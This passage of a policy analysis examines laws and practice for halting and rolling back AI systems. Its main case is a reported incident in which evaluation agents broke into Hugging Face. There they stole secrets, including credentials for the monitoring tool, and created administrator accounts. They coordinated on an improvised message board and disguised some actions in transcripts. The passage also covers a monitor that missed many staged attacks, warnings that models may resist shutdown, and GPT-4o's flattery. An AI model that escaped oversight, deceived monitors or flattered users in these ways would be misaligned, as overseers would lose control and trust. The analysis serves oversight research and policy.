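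Article 93 doesn't require a provider to show in advance that it could comply. A provider might be unable to separate European users from others, as Anthropic was unable to separate foreign nationals in June, and have to withdraw the model everywhere. However, if a provider offers commitments during talks about a systemic risk, the article lets the Commission make them binding, and these could include tests. For example, a provider could commit to halting its model within 15 minutes and to repeating the drill every three months. The provider would have to be willing to offer such commitments, or prefer drills to a withdrawal.

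The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet their obligations, adds written procedures. Signatories to its safety and security chapter, including OpenAI, agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary when its systemic risks are unacceptable. They also agree to report serious incidents to the AI Office within deadlines that depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for certain other harms. A company could meet all of these reporting deadlines while the model was still running.

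It is also unclear whether the reporting duties apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The Next Web raises this question about the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI maintains that the model behind it was never on the market.

### What American states ask for

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability, but Governor Newsom vetoed it (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*). Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown," which meant ending the training and operation of the model and of every modified version under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to describe the conditions for ordering a shutdown and consider the risk that it would disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators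 of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers who were training or running such models.

SB 1047 would have required two things that the AI Kill Switch Act does not. Developers would have needed a shutdown capability before training began, while they could still design the system to accommodate it, and an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Because the bill required that developers be able to shut down a model "promptly", an auditor would have had good reason to ask how long a shutdown took. But the bill set no time limit, so the auditor and the developer could have disagreed about whether a shutdown was prompt enough.

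SB 53, which California passed a year later, drops the shutdown requirement. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting.

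A shutdown can still become a legal obligation under SB 53 if a large developer promises one, because the law requires such developers to follow their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state could enforce a promise to halt a model within 15 minutes much more easily than a promise to take "appropriate action", so lawyers will probably recommend the vaguer wording.

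Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy after deploying the system. The act is sometimes described as a shutdown law, but only the bill as introduced would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The policy must be reasonable and consider guidance such as NIST's framework or ISO's AI standard (ISO/IEC 42001). The ISO standard mentions rollback only as an example of something a plan could contain.

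States can also set requirements for the AI they buy. In September 2026, Oregon's governor ordered new safeguards for the state's AI purchases, including independent safety reviews and consideration of a kill switch for certain systems, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. A purchasing contract could go further than most of these laws by making payment depend on a successful timed halt, though it would bind only companies that wanted the state's business.

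The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would as introduced bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. This might prevent a state from using audits to test shutdowns. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but that text to do this had not appeared.

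### Whether an auditor would test a shutdown

Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of frontier developers. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, lists it among the state measures the company has supported. An audit could test a developer's shutdown capability, but the auditor would need a standard to check it against.

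As with ISO/IEC 42001, an audit against a developer's own safety framework would test shutdown only if the framework promised a stop time. Unless the law required audits to test shutdown, a customer would have to read the framework to know whether the audit had covered it.

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that has the same weakness and is also voluntary. The Associated Press describes it as largely focused on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. An external auditor could time a shutdown as part of that assessment, but a company that chose a paperwork review instead would face no legal penalty.

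Two California bills that had passed the legislature by September deal with auditors. SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified, independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would create rules on auditors' registration, independence and transparency. Both would make it easier to find someone competent to run a shutdown test, but neither aim includes setting how many minutes a shutdown may take.

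### The trading rule with a kill function

Financial regulators have already written many of the missing requirements into law. RTS 6, an EU regulation that has applied since 2018, covers investment firms whose computers place orders automatically. A faulty program can place thousands of bad orders before anyone has read the first alert, so firms have very little time to stop it.

Each firm must have a *kill functionality* that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the markets it trades on. It must know which algorithm and trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one program's orders without cancelling the rest. An AI developer needs much the same information about its agents and their credentials. RTS 6 also limits part of the detection time by requiring monitoring systems to generate an alert within five seconds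 of the relevant event.

The firm must assess and validate its trading systems, controls and business continuity plans every year. The risk management staff write a report, internal auditors check it and senior managers approve it. The firm must also run stress tests at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. It must test its continuity plans every year, and it must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading.

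The doubled load is worth copying because tests under too light a load can miss the kind of fault that blocked the control rods at Browns Ferry.

RTS 6 is an incomplete model. The firm assesses itself each year, and the assessment doesn't require any particular number of successful cancellations. The word "immediately" is also no more precise than "promptly". The stop function cancels only orders that have not yet gone through, so the firm may be left holding shares it never meant to buy, much as an agent's payments remain sent after its developer halts it. Still, regulators have imposed a stop function, a limit on alert times and a yearly check on a whole industry of fast automated systems, so it is hard to argue that such a law is impossible in principle.

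### Whether a law should require a test

Opponents of a statutory test can argue that it would be disruptive, because AI agents are becoming part of banking, power and water systems. CyberScoop's article argues that a mandatory kill switch would build a point of failure into all of these systems. It compares the switch with the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the following year. The article also predicts that foreign governments will avoid American agents that a company can switch off remotely.

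Much of this is an argument against having the switch, not against testing it. Even without a law, a developer that hosts its own model can refuse every request, as Anthropic showed in June. The security concern is more serious, because anyone who seized control of a central shutdown switch could take down every service that relied on the model. Requiring two people to approve a halt would reduce that risk but slow the decision. A good test would measure this delay and check whether an intruder could order a halt.

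The direct cost of a drill is probably modest. A company that earns $500 million a year from a model would lose about $57,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% of that revenue, if it halted the whole service for 15 minutes every three months and earned nothing during the halts. Its customers could lose far more, particularly those without a fallback. The company could tell customers the week of a drill but not the hour, exempt emergency services from the full halt, and test their fallbacks separately. Paul's objection about prescription software is stronger for small companies, which is a reason to keep a revenue threshold.

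A published report that a halt takes 14 minutes, and that the slowest copies run in a particular data centre, would help an attacker. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information requests, so a regulator could examine detailed drill logs without releasing them. But if the regulator released nothing, outsiders would have to trust an assurance that the shutdown works. The regulator could publish whether each company met its limit, when the last drill took place and how many drills had failed, while keeping the technical details private.

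The main argument for requiring a test is that an untested shutdown capability can give false assurance. Semafor, reporting on the bill in July 2026, warned that clever models may resist shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. If a law requires only a capability, a company can simply declare that it has one, and others may then take more risks because they believe the system can be stopped. A test can also mislead if the company runs it when usage is low and on a model that doesn't resist shutdown. But a failed test reveals a problem while there is still time to fix it, which a declaration can't do.

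Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has called a kill switch "not enough" and urged continuous automated monitoring instead, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). A system needs both, since monitoring alone would only record the damage, and the order to stop might never come without it. A statutory test should therefore begin with a staged danger that the monitor has to detect, rather than with a manager pressing a button.

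Congress does not need to set the time limit for a shutdown in the statute, since any figure in minutes would soon be out of date. It could instead require companies to set a limit for each serious harm, justify it to the regulator, and meet it in unannounced drills after major changes. The regulator could impose a shorter limit. Before anyone could design those drills, the law would have to settle who gives the shutdown order, what it shuts off and when it is justified. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) raises these questions.

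## What a rollback restores and what it leaves changed

The laws and bills above are mostly about stopping a system. An operator that wants to keep its service running can instead return to an earlier version, but that version has to work with everything around it that has changed since. Restoring it also doesn't recall the emails the faulty version sent, or reverse its payments and edits to records.

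### What has to match

Besides its weights, a deployed AI system has at least six other parts that affect what users get, and each can change in an update or soon after.

| Component | What can go wrong in a rollback |
|---|---|
| Weights | The developer has deleted the old checkpoint, or has no servers ready to run it |
| System prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation | Instructions written to restrain the new model make the old one refuse ordinary requests |
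| Safety filters | Filters tuned to the new model miss the old model's typical mistakes |
| Tools | The old model sends commands in a format that the tools no longer accept |
| Retrieval data, the documents that the system looks up | The documents that caused the fault are still there |
| Stored memory about users | The old software can't read notes in the new format, or it reads notes that the faulty version wrote |
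| Customers' integrations | Customers have already rewritten their own software to suit the new version |

If each of the seven has an old and a new version, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Customers have normally used only two of them, all old and all new. An operator that restores only the weights puts one of the other 126 into service, probably for the first time and during an emergency.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends preparing a complete recovery package for agents that modify themselves. The package would include the earlier configuration, the tool and API versions, the settings that turn features on or off, and any steps needed to convert stored memory back. The paper also recommends that operators test the recovery procedure rather than rely on "an informal instruction to restore a prior prompt".

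Memory is the hardest component to restore because users keep adding to it. If a developer rolls back four days after an update, it can restore a copy of the memory from before the update and lose four days of notes that users wanted to keep, or it can keep those notes, including any that the faulty model wrote. To have both options, the developer must save a copy before the update.

### Four reversals and how long they took

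On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after an incomplete software update. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement with the US markets regulator whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, a technician had copied new trading code to only seven of eight servers. The new code reused a marker on customers' orders that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, so the marker still switched it on at the eighth server. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg afterward. The server therefore kept buying and selling shares for orders it had already filled.

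Knight's staff tried to solve the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers. This made the problem worse, because incoming orders still used the marker in its new meaning, and the old code responded to it by switching on Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight sent the faulty orders for about 45 minutes, at an average cost of roughly $10 million a minute. It could have prevented them. Starting at 8:01 am, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them.

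CrowdStrike, which sells security software for Windows computers, reversed a bad update quickly but could not reach the machines that needed the fix. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released a faulty configuration file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. By then, the file had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

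Some computers kept crashing and could not stay online long enough to receive the good file. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers a workaround, which was to delete the bad file on each of these machines. The number of computers running the software reached 97% of its normal level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). An AI developer whose agent runs as a program on customers' computers could have the same difficulty if an update broke the agent, because the fix would have to arrive through the broken program.

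On 12 June 2025, a faulty feature brought down much of Google's cloud service, and Google needed about 40 minutes to turn it off, even though it had prepared a switch for doing so. The feature was a set of new checks that Google had added two weeks earlier to Service Control, a program that decides whether customers' requests are within their quotas. Google's incident report, a copy of which was posted by its customer Ventrata, describes the switch as a "red button". Google had released the code one region at a time without trouble because only a particular policy change could trigger the fault, and none occurred during the release (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 12 June an automated update made such a change, and Google's systems copied the new data around the world almost at once instead of releasing it gradually like the code.

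According to BTW Media's timeline, engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, had the red button ready after about 25, and finished applying it everywhere after about 40. Google (2025) reports that the outage ended after three hours. Most regions recovered within two hours. During the recovery in us-central1, the largest region, so many parts of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on. The outage also affected the service through which customers use Google's Gemini models.

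Of the four cases, OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the closest to this section's subject. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI was sure something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

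OpenAI therefore took between three and four days from the first release to decide on the rollback, and one more day to carry it out. It says the rollback took 24 hours because it needed to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. In a post of 29 April, reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones.

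OpenAI could have detected the problem much sooner, since some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its other evaluations looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of its release tests measured flattery. An automatic rollback that relied on the same measurements would probably have left the update in place.

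### Undoing what the system has done

The rollback restored the old model for ChatGPT's users, but it could not undo what people had already done on the faulty version's advice. OpenAI has found that the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse in some cases, although it has no evidence that this happens broadly. Any such memories the faulty version saved could still influence the old version after the rollback.

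*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into what the agent has in its context, such as its instructions and the information it has collected, and what it has changed in the world. An operator can restore the context from a saved copy, but whether the operator can undo the changes in the world depends on what the agent did.

| What the agent did | How to reverse it | What may remain |
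|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Nothing to reverse | Nothing, if the agent told nobody |
| Changed a file | Restore a saved copy | Decisions that people made using the wrong version |
| Bought shares | Sell them | A loss, if the price has fallen |
| Sent an email | Send a correction | The recipient has read the first one |
| Published a patient's medical record | Take it down | Anyone may have copied it |

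Knight could reverse its trades only by selling the shares it had bought and buying back those it had sold. It had built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost $460 million, roughly 7% of their value.

In computer science, a *compensating action* is a step that offsets an earlier one. *POLAR* (2026) traces its use in AI agents to the saga, a database technique from 1987, and describes two systems that use it. SagaLLM plans the compensating actions when it plans the task, and carries them out in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS records actions as they happen so that a separate undo agent can reverse them.

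Suppose an agent creates a customer's account, charges their card and emails a receipt. To undo this, it would send a correction, refund the charge and then delete the account. The order matters because the refund may need details stored in the account.

Compensation can fail too. If an agent has taken 20 actions, and each compensating action works 99% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all 20 work is:

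0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Roughly one rollback in five would leave something changed, and the chance is higher if any tool lacks a way to reverse its actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes rollback as the most demanding of the six ways it lists to intervene in an agent's work, partly because the tools themselves have to provide these reversals.

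Restoring an agent can also cause new damage. Suppose an operator saves a copy of an agent at 10:00, the agent pays a supplier at 10:05, and the operator restores the copy at 10:10. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it may pay the supplier again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites several recent papers on this problem, most not yet peer-reviewed. One describes how an attacker could exploit the problem to repeat an action or bring back an old permission. The remedy is to keep a separate record of the agent's external actions and check it before the agent continues. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent to use in its next attempt.

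Few research systems support any form of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found it in 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. That figure combines restoring an agent's memory, reversing a workflow and undoing effects on the outside world, so it overstates how common each one is. According to the survey, two common tests of agents, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an agent acted correctly but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong action. The survey covers research, so commercial products may do better or worse.

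Operators could avoid some of the problem by knowing which actions are reversible before allowing them. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that tools declare this in a shared format, with separate treatment for actions that disclose information. When an agent is about to act, *POLAR* searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse the action, and blocks the action if it scores too low. A declaration is simpler to check but is only as reliable as the person who wrote it. The search needs no declaration but may find a sequence that does not work in practice. An operator could use both methods and ask a person to approve any action that neither classifies as reversible.

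*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) makes a broader proposal for standard processes to undo agents' actions across organisations. These would protect users whose agents malfunction or fall under an attacker's control, and could limit the damage if a malicious message spread from one agent to another. Some industries already have such arrangements, but a wave of hijacked agents could create more requests to undo actions than those arrangements could handle. Chan and colleagues accept that nobody can undo physical harm done by a robot, and they see a risk that developers who expect to be able to undo mistakes would supervise their agents less carefully.

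### How certification handles a return to the old version

Car regulators already require a form of rollback. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers software updates in vehicles. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its update management system and must sign a declaration that "the necessary processes" are installed and will be maintained. For each update, the manufacturer must record the update's purpose, the vehicle functions it may affect, and confirmation that it passed its checks.

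The regulation also sets requirements for the vehicle. The main one for over-the-air updates, as summarised in a presentation by Zastrow (2021) of the car maker Stellantis, is that if an update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or be put in a safe state. An update may start only when the vehicle has enough power to finish it or to recover from a failure. An AI developer could adopt the same rule by releasing a new model only if it has enough servers to go back to the old one.

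The form for approving a vehicle type has a space for the testing organisation and the date of its report. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on the process certificate alone, whereas a developer certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can. But the duty to restore the old version applies to updates that fail or stop partway. CrowdStrike's file, Google's policy change and OpenAI's model were all delivered as intended and then caused problems. The regulation relies mainly on checks before release to prevent such faults, and it doesn't limit how long restoring the old version may take.

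Knight's case shows how the process half of such schemes can fail. Five months before the losses, its chief executive signed a required annual certification. The rule required him to certify that Knight's risk controls complied with it, but the document he signed said only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he hadn't noticed. The SEC treated this as a violation. Correct wording would not have stopped the faulty orders, though, because Knight had never considered in its reviews what would happen if its order router malfunctioned.

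Aviation engineers test the return to a simpler system much more directly, using a method called *run-time assurance*. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an early version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. A complex controller runs the system most of the time while a monitor watches it. If the system gets too close to danger, a switch hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified thoroughly. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup controller was based on the control laws of the older 747. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, applies the idea to aircraft functions that are too complex to assure by ordinary methods. It concentrates the assurance requirements on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function.

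The method depends on switching early enough. The simple controller can recover from some situations but not all, so engineers first work out the region from which it can. Let *d* be the distance to the edge of that region when the system first meets the monitor's condition for switching. Let *v* be the fastest that the complex controller could move the system towards the edge, and *t* the time until the simple controller has taken over. The complex controller remains in charge during that time and could move the system by as much as *v* × *t*. The simple controller can therefore be sure of recovering only if:

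v × t < d

Suppose a drone with a top speed of 20 metres per second is flying towards a fence, and its simple controller can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from full speed takes 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres, so the recoverable region ends 50 metres from the fence. If the monitor and switch together take half a second, the drone could cover another 10 metres in that time, so the monitor has to act while the drone is still more than 60 metres away. If the switch took three seconds, a drone that triggered it at 60 metres would reach the fence just as the simple controller took over.

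An AI developer can use the same reasoning to set a deadline for a rollback. If a faulty agent can corrupt up to 100 customer records a minute, and staff can repair at most 3,000 before the business opens, the developer has less than 30 minutes from the first bad record to complete the rollback, whereas GPT-4o's took 24 hours.

Run-time assurance also suits systems that change every week, because the complex controller can change without new verification of the simple one, as long as *v* and the recoverable region stay the same. But an AI developer would have to estimate both, just as it estimates the available time. An older model is also a weaker backup than the simple controller in Simplex, because the developer knows the older model better than the new one but has not verified it.

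### What a rollback test must measure

A rollback test should measure the time from when the fault first appears until the last affected user has a working service again. Timing only the switch back to the earlier version would have recorded 78 minutes for CrowdStrike and missed the days of recovery that followed. The developer should report how long the slowest users waited as well as the average, since the average alone could hide customers whose machines never received the fix.

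The test also has to establish that every server was rolled back. If one server in eight is wrong, as at Knight, checking one server at random will miss it seven times in eight. If one in 1,000 is wrong, checking 100 at random will miss it 90% of the time. Software can compare all seven components on every server with a record of what should be there, so testers have little reason to rely on a sample.

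A system may behave differently after a rollback even if its version number matches the old one, especially if its memory or retrieval data has changed. Before each update, the developer can save a set of test requests and the current system's typical answers. After a rollback, the developer can send the same requests and check whether the answers differ by more than normal variation. Some of the requests should test for the behaviour that led to the rollback, such as flattery in the case of GPT-4o.

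Developers need to run the test under full load, as they do when testing a halt, and some time after the update. Going back after an hour is easier than going back after a month, when customers have changed their software and the system has saved thousands of notes in a new format. If an update makes a rollback impossible, for example by deleting the old copy of users' memory, the developer should find out before releasing it.

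To test the rollback of an agent, the developer can have it take known actions on a copy of the service and then see which ones the operator can undo. Suppose the agent takes 100 such actions. The operator might undo 70 exactly, offset 20 at some cost, be unable to reverse seven, and fail to find three. The three missed actions are the most worrying, because the operator would have told customers that the clean-up was complete. The test should also check whether the restored agent repeats anything it did before the rollback.

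Finally, somebody has to check that the test itself left nothing behind. Knight ran a disaster recovery test with test data one weekend in October 2011. When trading began on Monday, one of its desks was still using that data to generate prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

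## Whether AI developers can stop their systems in time

The most detailed public record of an AI developer stopping its own systems is OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident. Agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing how well those models could hack. The report gives the time of many events to the minute.

The incident happened during internal evaluations of an unreleased research model and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than customers get. OpenAI reports no effect on customers' data or its services. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI could withdraw ChatGPT, but much better evidence of how detection, decision and execution work in a real emergency.

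### How long OpenAI took

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage, and staff take the affected service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run a command on a Hugging Face server |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
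| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face and blocks new runs of the evaluation |
| 23 July | Staff have reported shutting down all workloads that use this family of models |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives |
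| 29 July | OpenAI finds another checkpoint of the same family and shuts it down |

On 11 and 12 July, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face worker to having administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of servers that work together) in less than 13 hours. The alert that started OpenAI's response came almost eight days after the agents' first command.

The attack on Hugging Face ended without OpenAI stopping it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from two AI safety organisations, found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs terminated on 12 July. The researchers could not explain why so many had ended at about the same time. In functional safety terms, the attack was a demand that the stop function failed to meet.

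The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and staff did not at first connect it with the break-in at Hugging Face. They had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. They made the connection three days later, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

### Two weeks of warning

The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in thirteen hours. OpenAI had longer than that to act, because the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the first command ran on a Hugging Face server.

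On 27 June, responders traced the alert to agents using an internal software service as an improvised message board. They investigated and let the run continue. After the second alert, on 5 July, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version early on 6 July. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service less than 47 hours later.

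Casar (2026), the member of Congress who co-wrote the proposal for a federal AI department, complained to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had allowed evaluations to continue after both alerts. This is accurate for the first alert, but after the second OpenAI made a different mistake. It repaired the service, fixing the route the agents had used, and then resumed the evaluations without establishing why the agents had been looking for a route.

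OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that an internal team had seen unauthorized internet access and message-board activity as early as late May. The leaders handling the July incident did not know how significant this activity was. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals should have prompted an earlier response.

On 27 June, the people on call saw the alert and decided not to act, so a faster switch would have made no difference. A drill could test that decision by giving staff ambiguous alerts, some from real incidents and some harmless, and counting both the dangerous runs they let continue and the harmless ones they stopped. A drill that stages an obvious attack would not test it.

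METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some refused to take part, but according to Casar, none alerted a human.

### Between the alert and the stop

On 19 July, staff stopped the first runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Agents kept working in the meantime. At 14:43, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. They took control of an underlying server at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48.

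If staff had paused the evaluation within 30 minutes of the alert, it would have stopped by 12:33, before any of this. These five and a half hours are the best evidence in the record for putting a deadline on the decision. But staff didn't connect the alert with this evaluation until later, so a deadline would have helped only if it had also required them to pause everything that might have caused the alert.

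Stopping the runs did not remove what the agents had set up. In the first hours of 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created, shut down six groups of programs that models had started, and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. The account from 16:48 remained until 00:55, more than seven hours after staff began stopping the runs.

Such leftovers remain dangerous after the agents that made them have gone. Also on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The system was therefore still unsafe when the earlier runs ended, and a stop time measured only to that point would have been too short.

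### The checkpoint that turned up later

OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all workloads using this family of models. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the model mainly responsible. On 29 July, it shut down one more of the family's checkpoints, which had been handling little traffic.

The report of 23 July was therefore wrong, and OpenAI took up to six days to find out. It was searching inside a single company for models that only a few staff used, and the whole company was helping to look. The search is harder for a developer whose model also runs in other firms' data centres.

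A checkpoint that serves little traffic is easy to miss. Suppose a developer runs 50 checkpoints of a model, and one of them answers one request in 10,000. If the developer halts the other 49 and measures success by the drop in total traffic, the halt looks 99.99% complete. But the remaining checkpoint still works fully, and a single agent running on it could do as much damage as an agent running on any other.

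OpenAI then set out to control the weights as well as the jobs. It moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. These measures make it harder to start a forgotten copy, but a copy that a server has already loaded can keep running, so the developer still has to search for those.

The search also affects how to score a halt. OpenAI staff believed they had finished four days after the alert of 19 July, but the company did not shut down the last known checkpoint until ten days after the alert. Someone outside the team that carried out the halt should do the final search, and the developer should report the later time.

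### The hour OpenAI allows

In August, OpenAI set time limits for raising alerts and responding to them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, or piece of text, and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging the activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have another 30 minutes to either show conclusively that the alert is false or pause the activity.

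Set against the attack on Hugging Face, the time budget is:

time until the monitor notices + 30 minutes + 30 minutes + execution time < 13 hours

This leaves 12 hours for noticing the activity and carrying out the pause, and OpenAI's August rule sets no time limit on either. The 35 seconds that OpenAI later gave for Control Room would take up almost none of that time. On these figures, the rule is fast enough for an attack like this one. If agents did the same work 13 times faster, it would be too slow even if noticing the activity and carrying out the pause were instant.

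Thirteen hours is the right limit only if the goal is to prevent widespread control of Hugging Face's systems. Agents obtained their first credentials for those systems at 04:38 on 11 July, before the 13 hours began, and posted them on the message board 26 minutes later, at 05:04. An alert that met OpenAI's 30-minute target could therefore have arrived after hundreds of other agents had access to the credentials. To prevent the theft, OpenAI would have had to respond to an earlier sign. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, three days before the theft, so responding to that would have left plenty of time.

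The rule also depends on people following it. The shutdown of a research run in September 2026 took more than twice the hour allowed for the alert and decision, though even that delay would have fitted within the 13 hours.

OpenAI plans to reduce this dependence on people by ending evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert and, in the longer term, by making shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems. It has also been developing tools to halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task. In an attack involving 700 agents, staff who had to identify and stop each one separately would lose most of the time gained by a fast alert.

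The monitoring requirement has gaps. As of August, it covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of the more capable Astra with tools. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored many training runs and most internal coding work in this way, but not the evaluations in which the incident happened. Extending the monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so a team that spends $10 million running a model would spend about $2 million more to monitor it. This expense gives developers a reason to exempt work that looks low-risk, as internal evaluations once did.

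### Whether the new monitor would have caught it

OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Allowing half an hour for a decision, staff could then have paused the agents about a day before the breach.

This was a retrospective test by OpenAI, which built the monitor. The company had already studied the incident closely and, for its wider review of past runs, had made its monitors better at recognizing the same kinds of behaviour. OpenAI does not say how many false alarms the deployed version would have raised over the same period. A monitor that pages staff 50 times a day would also have caught the attack, but staff might have learned to ignore it. An earlier page is also useful only if somebody acts on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

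No outsider has confirmed the claim. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, but their work did not cover the company's response or its planned improvements, and they did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. Casar has asked about reported cases in which OpenAI disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, and says no OpenAI document confirms or denies them.

The monitor relies partly on the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before acting. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including some by Anthropic, has found that this text does not always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to reduce it. In July, the chains of thought often described very openly what the agents were doing.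 This helps explain why a monitor reading them afterwards would do well, but the chains of thought in the next incident may be less open.

Agents also tried to falsify their records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained actions that an agent had successfully disguised, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors see. If so, the disguises would not have delayed an alert, but METR did not check OpenAI's claim.

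Anthropic has published a more demanding kind of test. According to Axios, it ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks past its monitoring in ten trials. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. It must have caught the other 12 in some trials and missed them in others, so across all 400 attempts it succeeded at least

(8 × 10 + 12 × 1) ÷ 400 = 23%

of the time, and at most

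(8 × 10 + 12 × 9) ÷ 400 = 47%.

A rule about how quickly staff must respond would not help with the 20 attacks that the monitoring never caught, because staff would receive no alert. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

Anthropic's results look worse than OpenAI's claim but are more useful, because Anthropic staged many attacks and counted the failures, whereas OpenAI reported one success on an incident it already understood. If OpenAI staged 40 attacks and timed each alert, it could also measure the first term in the time budget, which is currently unknown.

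### The night Claude Fable 5 went offline

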